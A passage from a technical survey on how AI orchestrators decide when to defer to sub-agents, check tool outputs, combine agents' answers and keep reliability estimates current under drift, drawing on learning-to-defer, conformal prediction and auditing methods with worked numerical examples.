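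L · (1 − r_j(x)) + c_j,

and the orchestrator should pick the component with the lowest total. This is the router's rule with λ equal to 1/L. In the routing example, the large sub-agent's extra 10 points of reliability are worth the extra 0.9 cents per call if an error costs more than 9 cents. Using one λ for every request therefore makes sense only if errors on all of them cost about the same.

The orchestrator may also be able to answer by itself. Learning to defer is the study of when a model should answer and when it should hand the case to someone else, originally a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule by comparing two chances of error. Suppose the model gives probability η_y(x) to each possible answer y. If it gives its likeliest answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − max_y η_y(x). If it hands over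 the case, the result is wrong with probability 1 − P(M = Y | x), where M is the expert's answer and Y is the right one. It should therefore hand over when

P(M = Y | x) ≥ max_y η_y(x),

which means that the expert is at least as likely to be right. If asking has a cost, that cost, as a fraction of L, comes off the left side. An orchestrator that is 85% sure should hand over to a sub-agent that is right 90% of the time if the call costs less than 5% of what an error costs.

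*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts, the model only has to compare itself with the best one. The rule also generalises the older Chow's rule, under which a model declines to answer when its confidence is below a fixed threshold. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) explains that this threshold corresponds to the known accuracy of an expert. A fixed threshold is therefore right only as long as the expert stays that accurate.

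According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), a wrong decision about whether to delegate lowers expected accuracy by the difference between the orchestrator's and the sub-agent's chances of error. Suppose the orchestrator estimates that a sub-agent is right 90% of the time, but the true figure has fallen to 80%. If the orchestrator itself would be right 85% of the time, delegating lowers accuracy by 5 points. If it would be right only 70% of the time, delegating is still the better choice, so the overestimate does no harm.

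The obvious way to apply the rule is to train the model, estimate the expert's reliability separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a small model's capacity. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. If the model learns from all the cases, its line suits neither group. If it learns together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one. Their training method treats deferral as one more possible answer, ⊥, and minimises

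−ln p_y − (1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0) · ln p_⊥,

where p_y and p_⊥ are the probabilities the network gives to the right answer and to deferral. If the expert is right with probability a, the best outputs are η_y/(1 + a) for each answer and a/(1 + a) for deferral. With a 70% chance for the model's best answer and 80% for the expert, these are 0.39 and 0.44, so the network defers.

A fixed deferral rule builds the expert's old accuracy into the network. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) let the rule change over time. They simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people labelling a series of images. With one of these experts, whose accuracy fell sharply partway through, a system with a fixed rule was right on 90.4% of images, while one that also received the expert's latest known result was right on 93.7%.

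Accuracy was still 93.3% when the system received no results, so most of that gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern during training. Results mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, but even during an unexpected 15-point drop they added only 0.58 points. Vendors' updates follow no regular pattern, so the 0.58-point gain is probably the better guide to what an orchestrator can expect. Mou and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers, which is a reason to explore occasionally.

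### When a check pays

Suppose an undetected error costs 50, a check costs 1, and rejecting a correct output costs 4 because someone has to redo the work. The checker misses 20% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs. For a component with reliability r, the expected cost of a call is

without a check: 50(1 − r),

with a check: 1 + 0.2 · 50(1 − r) + 0.05 · 4r.

The value of the check is the difference, 40(1 − r) − 1 − 0.2r. It is positive when r is below 39/40.2, or about 97%.

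An orchestrator that estimates reliability at 98% will therefore skip the check. If the estimate is right, this saves 0.4 units per call. If reliability has fallen to 90%, skipping the check loses 2.8 units per call. That loss is seven times the saving, so a team should be slow to stop checking.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much an error costs. With the same checker, it is 71% when an error costs 5 and 99.7% when it costs 500. Few teams could establish a reliability of 99.7%, because being 95% confident of it would take about 1,000 graded calls without an error. When errors cost that much, it is simpler to keep checking.

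Checks are more valuable when reliability is estimated separately for each kind of request. If an error loses 20 units, checking is worthwhile only when reliability is below 92.6%. The search tool was right 91.5% of the time overall in tests, so an orchestrator using only that figure would check every call and gain 0.18 units per call. With separate estimates, it would check only the ambiguous requests, where the tool is right 60% of the time, and gain 0.53 units per call.

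A poor checker can still be worth using if errors are common. In the block-planning experiment, GPT-4 caught only 7 of 45 invalid plans and wrongly rejected one of 55 valid ones. Samani and Atkeson use these counts to weigh 100 checks and one wrongful rejection against seven prevented errors. At the costs above, the checks and the rejection total 104 units, and the prevented errors save 350. But this checker is worth using only until the planner's reliability exceeds 86%, while the better checker is worth using up to 97%.

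#### Cheap and expensive checks

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems that have both a fallible check that uses few resources and a trustworthy one that uses many. The fallible check gives each output a score w. If w is a calibrated probability that the output is correct, the best policy is to accept outputs that score above an upper threshold, reject those that score below a lower one, and send the rest to the trustworthy check.

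The thresholds come from comparing average costs. Suppose an expensive but perfect check costs 1, accepting an error costs 50 and rejecting a correct output costs 4. If w is the probability that the output is correct, accepting it costs 50(1 − w) on average and rejecting it costs 4w. Accepting is cheapest when w is above 98%, rejecting is cheapest when w is below 25%, and checking is cheapest in between. If the check cost more than 3.7, it would never be worth using.

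Kiyani and colleagues tested a version that adjusts both thresholds as results arrive, using a language model that solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. With a strong, resource-intensive check on every step, the model solved 44.2% of puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the adaptive policy it solved 43.1% and used 2.87, and with the weak check alone it solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the model solved 60% with the adaptive policy, using 2 strong checks per problem, and 63.5% with the strong check alone, using 2.8. The policy avoided a smaller share of strong checks on these problems because the weak check's scores were less decisive.

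### Acting on an uncertain estimate

The value of checking a single call is linear in r, so only the mean of the estimate matters. If the mean is 98%, the orchestrator should skip the check whether it comes from 50 grades or 5,000.

A possible update affects the decision to check because it changes the tool's expected reliability. Suppose a tool was 98% reliable when last graded and would be 90% reliable after a bad update. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that such an update has happened is above 12%, where the expected gain from checking if it has happened (0.12 × 2.82) roughly equals the expected loss if it hasn't (0.88 × 0.40). Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one change passes 12% after eight weeks, though not every change would do so much damage. A team can therefore give its estimates an expiry date,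 after which it resumes checking unless new grades have come in.

The spread of the estimate matters when the consequences depend on the total number of errors across many calls. Suppose a team can correct up to eight errors in a batch of 100 calls, but must redo the whole batch if there are more. With a tool known to be 95% reliable, the chance of nine or more errors is 6%. If the tool is equally likely to be 99% or 91% reliable, the mean is still 95%, but the chance rises to 28% because a low reliability would affect every call in the batch.

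Uncertainty about a tool's reliability can also make a good outcome more likely. If a task needs 20 correct calls in a row, the tool known to be 95% reliable succeeds 36% of the time and the uncertain one 48%. Whether the orchestrator should prefer the better-known tool therefore depends on the task. If the orchestrator will call an uncertain component again, trying it has the added benefit of providing information about its reliability.

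When nobody can say how likely a decline is, a robust rule considers the worst case. If reliability could be anywhere from 90% to 99%, skipping the check could lose up to 2.8 units per call and checking could lose up to 0.8, so the cautious choice is to check. This protects against a bad guess about the odds, but the orchestrator makes many unnecessary checks if the tool is stable.

When a team chooses among many components, the one with the best record tends to look more reliable than it is. If ten tools are all 85% reliable and each has 20 graded calls, the best record among them will average about 96%. A team that picks that tool should expect it to succeed on only 85% of later calls, even though nothing has changed. Partial pooling largely corrects this overestimate, so the team needs no extra allowance for uncertainty.

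### Combining answers

Suppose two agents answer the same yes-no question, and each is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. By Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each "no" divides them by 4. Working in log-odds is often easier, because each "yes" then adds ln 4, or about 1.39, and each "no" subtracts it. If the odds start even and the agents make independent errors, two "yes" answers give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. If the second agent is a copy of the first, its answer adds no information, so the probability stays at 80%.

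The starting odds matter too. If only one in ten such claims is true, two independent "yes" answers raise the probability to just 64%. When a checker's false-pass and false-rejection rates differ, its passes and rejections also need separate weights. In the block-planning experiment, a pass from GPT-4 multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by only 1.16, while a rejection divides them by about 8.6.

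Agents may instead report probabilities. A calibrated probability already includes the base rate, so the orchestrator must count the base rate only once when it combines several. Suppose 80% of code changes pass their tests, which is odds of 4 to 1, and two independent reviewers each give a change a 90% chance of passing, or 9 to 1. Each reviewer has raised the odds from 4 to 9, a factor of 9/4. The combined odds are 4 × (9/4)², or about 20 to 1, which is 95%. Multiplying the reviewers' own odds would give 81 to 1, or 99%, because it counts the base rate twice.

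#### Allowing for shared errors

Most pairs of language models fall between independence and copying, because their errors are correlated. If the two agents in the yes-no example have errors with correlation ρ, the probability that they are right when they agree is

(0.64 + 0.16ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ).

It is 94% when ρ is 0, 86% when ρ is 0.5, and 82% when ρ is 0.8.

Tempering is a simpler correction. The orchestrator multiplies each agent's log-odds by a number α, usually below 1, before adding them. If two agents each report 80% and α is one half, the combined estimate is 80%, which is right if the agents are copies but too cautious if they are independent. The best α also depends on which agents have answered. If only one of the two responds, an α of one half turns its 80% into 67%.

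A model of why the agents fail together can give better results. Suppose two agents read the same web page, which is right 85% of the time, and each reads it correctly 95% of the time. Each agent is then right 81.5% of the time. If the orchestrator treats them as independent, it will calculate that an answer they agree on is 95% likely to be right. The true figure is 85%, and more agents agreeing after reading the same page can't raise it above that. Two agents that read separate pages with independent errors would reach 95%, so a second source helps much more here than a second reader of the same page.

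A second opinion is also useless if it can't change the decision. If the orchestrator is 95% sure of an answer and an 80% reliable agent disagrees, the answer is still 83% likely to be right. Asking the agent helps only if disagreement would lead to some other step, such as asking a person to check.

### The case for a Bayesian orchestrator

Papamarkou and colleagues want to put all these decisions on one footing. Their proposed orchestrator works as follows:

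1. It keeps a probability for something that matters to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests.
2. It treats each message from a tool or agent as evidence. A model fitted to past messages and outcomes translates the message into a probability, and tempering reduces the weight of unreliable or overlapping sources.
3. It asks for more evidence only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth the cost. Otherwise it acts, stops, or passes the case to a person.

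It also keeps a distribution over each component's competence from one task to the next, and uses it for routing.

They argue that a language model's own probabilities are a poor substitute, because uncertainty about the next word differs from uncertainty about whether the task will succeed. Language models' predictions also violate consistency conditions that Bayesian updating would satisfy. Samani and Atkeson describe a robotics experiment that offers some support. A robot searched for household objects using a language model's knowledge of where people keep things. When the language model updated the robot's beliefs about locations directly, the robot failed in three of five simulated trials. Versions that updated those beliefs with Bayes' rule completed the tasks.

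#### Prompting, reinforcement learning and robust control

The main alternative is to describe the tools to a language model and let it choose which to use. In *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) set a penalty by hand for each of eight tools, with higher penalties for tools that were less reliable or harder to debug. The prompt told the model to draft up to four solutions, add up the penalties of the tools in each, and prefer the solution with the lowest total that would still be accurate. On questions of medium difficulty, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's average penalty from 25.1 to 13.5. On hard questions, the average hardly changed, going from 30.0 to 30.9.

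The researchers set the costs themselves, so the lower cost shows that the model followed the instructions. They also report better accuracy on most questions. But all five models they tested are now old, and if a tool deteriorates, its listed cost stays the same until someone edits the prompt.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, without storing explicit beliefs about each tool. Robust control chooses actions that are acceptable in the worst case. Neither requires specifying how messages relate to outcomes. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that explicit beliefs are better suited to deciding when to gather more information, abstain or call in a person. They admit there is little evidence that prompted systems perform worse because they lack explicit probabilities, and they present their own examples as design patterns rather than tested systems.

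#### Weaknesses of the proposal

Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from messages to probabilities may be wrong, especially after a shift, and that treating overlapping messages as independent makes the orchestrator overconfident. They propose recalibrating against outcomes, tempering the evidence, and abstaining or escalating when confidence is fragile. All except escalation require recent graded outcomes or good judgement about which sources overlap.

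One of their suggested formulas also needs care. It bases each agent's weight on exp(−βL), where L is the agent's total log loss over past tasks, so an agent that has answered 100 times gets less weight than an equally good one that has answered 10 times. If both lose 0.5 per answer on average and β is 0.1, the agent with more answers gets one ninetieth of the other's weight. Using average loss would avoid this, and discounting old losses would let the weights adjust when an agent changes.

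Calculating the exact value of more information usually takes too much computation, so Papamarkou and colleagues suggest looking one step ahead. This can miss evidence that is useful only in combination. Suppose the orchestrator is 90% sure of an answer and can consult independent agents that are each right 80% of the time. Two disagreements would overturn the answer but one would not, so a one-step calculation gives the first consultation no value. Yet a plan that consults a second agent only if the first disagrees raises accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units if avoiding an error is worth 50. The plan needs 1.26 consultations on average, so it has a net benefit if the penalty for each consultation is less than about 1.1 units.

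### Systems that adapt their reliance

Samani and Atkeson review several systems that change how much they rely on a language model as results come in, and conclude that this can improve performance. Two of the clearest examples use a language model to help with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best settings for an expensive experiment. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts the outcome of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.

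#### BORA

*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) lets the optimiser work alone until its progress stalls. The next step depends on the statistical model's average uncertainty, as a percentage of its highest level so far. Above 50%, the language model proposes new settings. Between 30% and 50%, the language model picks two of the optimiser's five candidates. Below 30%, the optimiser continues alone.

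A trust score determines how long the optimiser must stall before it can call the language model again. Each intervention scores 1 if it finds a new best result and at most 0.5 if it doesn't, and trust is the average of the last three scores. Trust starts at 0.9. If the first suggestion narrowly misses the best result, trust falls to 0.7 and the required stall becomes three steps longer. However, the formula responds only to changes in trust. If suggestions continue to miss narrowly, trust settles at 0.5 and the required stall stops growing, so the optimiser keeps regularly calling a language model that never helps.

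On two tasks, BORA's best results were up to 67% and 31% higher than those of the language model working alone. Samani and Atkeson cite the 67% figure in support of adaptive reliance, but the comparison removes the optimiser, so it mainly shows the benefit of having one. A better test would compare BORA with a version that calls the language model equally often but on a fixed schedule. The closest comparisons are with two optimisers that receive advice only at the start. Over six tasks, BORA did significantly better than HypBO (p = 0.02). It beat ColaBO on five of the six, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20).

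#### CALIPER

*CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing adaptive use of a language model's predictions with always using them and with never using them. The task was to find molecules that score well on two properties at once. Before the search, a language model in three expert roles predicted both properties for every candidate and stated its confidence.

CALIPER keeps a separate reputation for each expert on each property and updates it when a measurement arrives. It also compares three options: using the predictions with their stated confidence, using them without it, and ignoring them. For each option, it subtracts the predictions from the measurements and calculates how well the statistical model explains what is left, then gives more weight to the options with a better fit. The default is to use the predictions without stated confidence, and CALIPER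 stays close to it when there is little data. After eight measurements, 18% of the weight is still fixed on that default.

The table reports hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible score pairs the chosen molecules match or beat. Higher is better, and each figure is an average over five runs.

| Molecule dataset | Predictions never used | Always used | CALIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
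| ESOL (solubility) | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| FreeSolv (hydration) | 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.931 |

On ESOL and lipophilicity, the differences are no larger than the standard errors. On FreeSolv, always using the predictions clearly hurt the search and CALIPER avoided this, but the search without predictions had already found the best possible result. These experiments show that adapting can protect a system from bad predictions, but give little evidence that it works better than ignoring them.

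The protection was also incomplete. In simulations where every expert was misleading, the reputation system alone scored 0.426, compared with 0.392 for always using the predictions and 0.436 for never using them. The experts' stated confidence was also unreliable, since on ESOL it was higher when their errors were larger.

On a larger set of 300 lipophilicity candidates, CALIPER scored 0.940 and the search without predictions scored 0.945. All three language models that Chen and colleagues examined predicted lipophilicity scores that were too low, by an average of 0.20 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the experts' weights can't remove an error that all the experts make in the same direction. Measurements can reveal such an error, and the statistical model can then correct part of it.

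## Thresholds that limit the error rate under shift

A threshold based on costs is right only if the orchestrator's probabilities are calibrated. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, uses graded examples to set a threshold that limits how often an orchestrator discards the right answer. The limit holds even if the probabilities are miscalibrated, as long as new requests resemble the graded ones.

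### Split conformal prediction

Before it calls the search tool, an orchestrator may have to decide what a request means. For "growth rate of Georgia", a language model gives a probability to each candidate meaning, such as the country and the American state. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of the method, decides which candidates to keep:

1. For each of n graded requests, calculate a score for the correct candidate, here one minus the probability the model gave it.
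2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. This score is the threshold q.
3. For a new request, keep every candidate whose score is at most q.

Suppose nine graded requests have scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.85, and the team tolerates errors on 20% of requests. Since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, q is the eighth-smallest score, 0.55, and any candidate with a probability of at least 0.45 stays in the set. If the model gives 0.62 to the country and 0.35 to the state, only the country remains. If it gives them 0.50 and 0.47, both remain, and the orchestrator should ask the user.

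The correct candidate for the new request also has a score, still unknown, which makes ten scores in all. If the ten requests are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The correct candidate survives if its score is among the lowest eight, so its chance of surviving is 8/10. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same argument within a single group of cases. The 80% chance doesn't depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model leaves more surviving candidates and therefore leads to more questions for the user.

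The argument fails if the nine graded requests are simple and the new one is ambiguous, because the new request's score will then probably rank near the top.

Nine examples are also too few for a useful 95% guarantee. The method would need the tenth of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so it would have to keep every candidate. Avoiding this takes at least 19 examples. The 80% is also an average over all the sets of nine examples a team might have drawn. With one particular set, the coverage (the share of new requests whose correct candidate survives) could easily be anywhere from 52% to 97%.

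### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used this rule in KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow instructions in everyday language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model proposes four actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model is then asked which option is right, as a multiple-choice question, and KnowNo calculates the scores from the probabilities of the five letters. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

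The researchers calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They wanted 99% confidence that a threshold calibrated on this particular set would reach the target success rate. For a target of 85%, that means setting the threshold for a success rate of about 89%.

In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target success rate was 85%. The robot ended up with the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. When it never asked, its success rate was 62%. A simpler rule, which kept the most likely options until their probabilities added up to a set total, reached the same 87% but needed help in 81% of cases. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain letters, the success rate was still 87%, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases.

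KnowNo's guarantee limits the error rate over all cases, including those in which a person helped. In the kitchen tasks, the robot acted alone in 33% of cases, and the plan was wrong in 13% of all cases. If every wrong plan came from a case where the robot acted alone, 39% of its unaided choices were wrong. An orchestrator therefore needs a different guarantee if it must limit errors among the answers it accepts without help. KnowNo's guarantee also covers only the plan, not its physical execution, and the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

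Tasks with several steps break exchangeability even when outside conditions stay the same, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating a whole task as one example, scored by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. With a target success rate of 75%, a robot sorting toy food chose correctly at every step in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

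*LBAP* (2024) builds on KnowNo by also estimating whether an action is feasible. Samani and Atkeson present KnowNo as a way to limit risk when no independent check is available, such as when a robot can't verify which bowl a person means. The same rule could govern an agent that calls tools, with possible calls as the candidates. Developers would need a few hundred labelled tasks from the same stream of requests, and for long tasks they would have to label the right call at every step.

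### How much coverage a shift can cost

Suppose a threshold keeps the correct candidate on 93% of simple requests and 63% of ambiguous ones. If users send nine simple requests for every ambiguous one, coverage matches the guarantee of 90%. If they send the two kinds equally often, coverage falls to 78%.

The usual bound on this loss depends on the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the lost coverage can't exceed this distance. Here the distance is 0.4, because simple requests fell from 90% of the mix to 50%. The bound therefore guarantees only 50% coverage, although actual coverage is 78%.

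*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives a generally tighter bound from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the shares of old and new scores below any possible threshold. In the example, the distance is 12 points if the two kinds of request differ most at the threshold in use. The paper describes a case in which the total variation bound guarantees nothing but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports 90% coverage.

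Both bounds are more useful for understanding the risk than for measuring it. Total variation distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the two distributions, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* points out. Directly comparing old and new scores requires the correct answers to new requests, and a team that has those answers can recalibrate the threshold instead.

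### Weighting the graded examples

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for input shift. It weights each graded example by its density ratio, the importance weight used to re-estimate reliability on a new mix, and sets the threshold at a quantile of the weighted scores. In the example, the threshold would loosen enough to bring average coverage on the 50/50 mix back to 90%, perhaps with 98% on simple requests and 82% on ambiguous ones. More candidates would pass the threshold, so the orchestrator would ask more often.

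The guarantee holds only if the ratios are accurate and the relation between requests and right answers stays the same, so it doesn't cover component change. If developers know the kinds of request in advance, they can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind instead of using ratios. Each kind then has its own 90% guarantee, which holds however the mix changes, but each needs at least nine graded examples and preferably many more.

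Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, chose weights in advance instead of calculating them from the data. Recent examples can count more, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each step into the past. If w_i is the weight of example i, between 0 and 1, they prove that

lost coverage ≤ Σ_i w_i · d_i / (1 + Σ_i w_i).

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data and the distribution after swapping example i with the new case. If the swap doesn't change the distribution, example i adds nothing to the loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves its version of the bound by making these swaps one at a time.

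Suppose a vendor updated a tool 100 graded calls ago, and the team also has 500 grades from before the update. With equal weights, the old grades could lower coverage by up to 83 percentage points (500/601) if the two versions had nothing in common. If each grade instead gets 0.98 times the weight of the next newer one, the loss is at most 13 points. This weighting also makes the threshold noisier, just as discounting makes a success rate noisier. On records of electricity use in Australia, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to the target.

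Unlike density ratios, these weights require no knowledge of the shift. If there was no shift, they also keep the full guarantee, which badly estimated density ratios can lose.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the tolerated error rate after every call:

α(t+1) = α(t) + η(α − error(t)).

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the rate used to set the threshold for call t, and error(t) is 1 if the correct answer was discarded and 0 if it was kept. The step size η controls how fast the method reacts. With α at 10% and η at 0.05, each error lowers α(t) by 4.5 percentage points, which loosens the threshold, and each success raises α(t) by half a point.

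Adding up the updates over T calls gives

average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (ηT).

The numerator is bounded because α(t) can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When α(t) falls below 0, the method keeps every candidate and makes no errors, so α(t) rises again. When α(t) goes above 1, the method keeps no candidates and is always wrong, so α(t) falls. If α(t) starts at 10%, the average error after 1,000 calls must be within 1.9 percentage points of the target, however the requests or the tool changed.

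This guarantee covers only the long-run average. An error rate of 40% over 100 calls after a bad update and 2.5% over the next 400 averages 10%. So does an error rate of 5% on simple requests and 55% on ambiguous ones, if nine tenths of requests are simple. Even a rule that ignored the requests could meet the target, by keeping every candidate on nine of every ten calls and none on the tenth. Developers therefore also need to track errors for each period and each kind of request, and how many candidates the threshold keeps.

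The update also requires feedback after every call on whether the threshold kept the correct answer. An orchestrator gets this feedback when it asks the user, but may never get it when it acts on the only answer left.

### Adjusting a weak check with a strong one

Kiyani and colleagues handle these missing outcomes with random checks. Their system sends an output to the strong check when its weak score falls between the two thresholds, and it also sends a small random share of the outputs outside that range. The team sets a limit α on the share of wrong outputs that the system accepts on the weak score alone, and a limit β on the share of correct outputs that it rejects that way.

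Whenever the strong check finds a wrong output, the upper threshold τ moves:

τ ← τ + η · (a − α) / q,

where a is 1 if the weak score was above τ and 0 if not, and q is the probability that such an output would get a strong check. With α at 5% and η at 0.01, a wrong output in the middle zone, where q is 1, lowers the threshold by 0.0005. If one in ten high-scoring outputs gets a random check, a wrong one found there raises the threshold by 0.095. Dividing by q makes it count ten times, to stand for similar outputs that nobody checked. The lower threshold moves by a matching rule when the strong check finds a correct output.

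In the Sudoku experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in the 4×4 grids, DeepSeek-Chat gave the weak scores, and a program compared the digits with the solution. The adaptive result given earlier came from a limit of 1% on both error rates, and the researchers also tried looser limits:

| Limit on each error rate | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
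| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

A 5% limit on the error rate avoided 61% of the strong checks and reduced accuracy by 2.1 points. The measured error rates were 5.4% and 5.3%, although the weak scores changed as each grid filled up.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It makes no assumptions about the requests or the checks, but it allows the error rate to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks slowly. After 1,000 wrong outputs, with a one-in-ten chance of a random check, η at 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin is still about 35 percentage points.

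The limit also applies to the share of wrong outputs that the system accepts, so the number of accepted errors still depends on how often the component is wrong. If a tool is right 90% of the time and the system accepts 5% of its wrong outputs, 0.5% of calls result in an accepted error. If an update reduces the tool's reliability to 50%, that figure rises to 2.5%, even though the limit is still met. Like adaptive conformal inference, the method controls an average over all requests. Its thresholds depend only on the weak score, so one kind of request may have far more accepted errors than another.

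### Learning where an old model still works

A team can restore average coverage by recalibrating the threshold on a small set of new labels, but the average can still hide failures. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will be given. The model can reach 90% coverage by being right on all of those cases and wrong on all the others.

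The remedy uses half of the new labels to train a reliability model, called an audit model, that predicts whether the old model's answer is right. Its inputs include the old model's confidence and how far the case is from the old training data. The other half sets the conformal threshold.

One version of the method changes the old model's probabilities. If the old model assigns a 99% probability to an image showing a tumour, but the audit model gives that answer a 60% chance of being right, the probabilities become 60% for a tumour and 40% against. The method is then more likely to keep both answers. Another version leaves the probabilities unchanged and adjusts the threshold based on the audit model's prediction.

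Zhou and colleagues tested both on tissue images, 90% from the hospital where the old model was trained and 10% from another. All methods covered about 90% of images overall. The table shows coverage on the hardest images, those where the old model was right on at most a third of similar cases. It also shows how many of the two possible answers each method kept, averaged over all images.

| Method | 500 labels: hardest covered | Answers kept | 2,000 labels: hardest covered | Answers kept |
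|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, recalibrated threshold | 19.7% | 1.04 | 24.1% | 1.04 |
| Retrained model | 88.8% | 1.25 | 91.1% | 1.13 |
| Audit model changes probabilities | 78.8% | 1.05 | 89.7% | 1.03 |
| Audit model adjusts threshold | 83.7% | 1.09 | 87.9% | 1.06 |

Recalibrating the threshold alone left most of the hardest images uncovered. Retraining covered slightly more of them than the audit model did, but it kept more answers overall. With 500 labels, retraining covered 76.0% of moderately difficult images, while adjusting the threshold covered 87.4%. An orchestrator usually can't retrain a vendor's classifier, but it can train an audit model on the classifier's outputs.

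A method can raise coverage and still not give a usable answer. On a ten-class image test with 2,000 labels, the version that changes probabilities raised coverage of the hardest images from 45.8% to 88.8%, but its sets contained 8.3 of the ten classes on average. The orchestrator can use a set that large mainly as a signal to send the case elsewhere.

The audit model also needs enough labels to learn from. In a simulation with five classes, this version covered 67% of the hard cases with 200 labels and 87% with 2,000. If the data shift again after the team collects the labels, the guarantee no longer holds.

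## Learning when only the calls made are observed

Most ways of keeping an estimate current need fresh grades, but an orchestrator gets grades only for the calls it makes, and usually only for those it also checks. This selective feedback can make some errors permanent. For example, an orchestrator may choose sub-agent A, which is right 85% of the time, because B was right only 75% of the time when last tried. If an update raises B's reliability to 95%, the orchestrator will never get a grade that shows the improvement, and its accuracy on later calls will be 10 points lower than it could be. An orchestrator that overrates B will correct the error, because it will call B and observe the failures.

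The reverse is true of checks. An orchestrator that underrates a tool keeps checking it and learns it is better than expected, while one that overrates a tool stops checking and won't notice if the tool gets worse.

### How many calls to audit

The remedy is to check some calls at random, even when checking doesn't seem worthwhile on the current estimate. These audits reveal changes slowly. If the orchestrator audited 5% of calls, the discounted count that needed 46 grades to detect a fall from 95% to 70% reliability would need about 920 calls. The tool would make about 276 errors in that time, and the audits would catch about 14 of them.

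A higher audit rate shortens the delay but wastes more checks while the tool is working well. Suppose an error costs 5 and a check costs 1 and always finds the error, so that checking pays when reliability is below 80%. Each audit of the tool at 95% loses 0.75 on balance, and each check skipped at 70% loses 0.5. If the tool deteriorates once every N calls and the orchestrator needs n grades to notice, an audit rate of a costs about

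0.75 · a · N + 0.5 · n · (1/a − 1)

per deterioration. The cost is lowest when a = √(2n/3N). With n at 46 and N at 10,000, the best rate is 5.5%. Auditing 5% of calls costs about 810 units, compared with 2,350 for auditing 1% and 1,590 for auditing 20%. Because of the square root, a tool that deteriorates four times as often needs only twice the audit rate.

### Correcting for which calls were checked

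Orchestrators also check outputs because they look suspicious, and these checks make a tool seem worse than it is. Inverse-probability weighting, which Kiyani and colleagues use to adjust their thresholds, removes the bias if the orchestrator knows how likely it was to check each call. Let π_i be that probability for call i, and let a_i be 1 if the check took place and 0 if not. With y_i as the grade, the estimate from n calls is

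R̂ = (1/n) Σ_i a_i · y_i / π_i.

Since a_i equals 1 with probability π_i, the average value of a_i · y_i / π_i is π_i · y_i / π_i, which is y_i. Each call therefore contributes its true grade on average, even though most calls are not graded.

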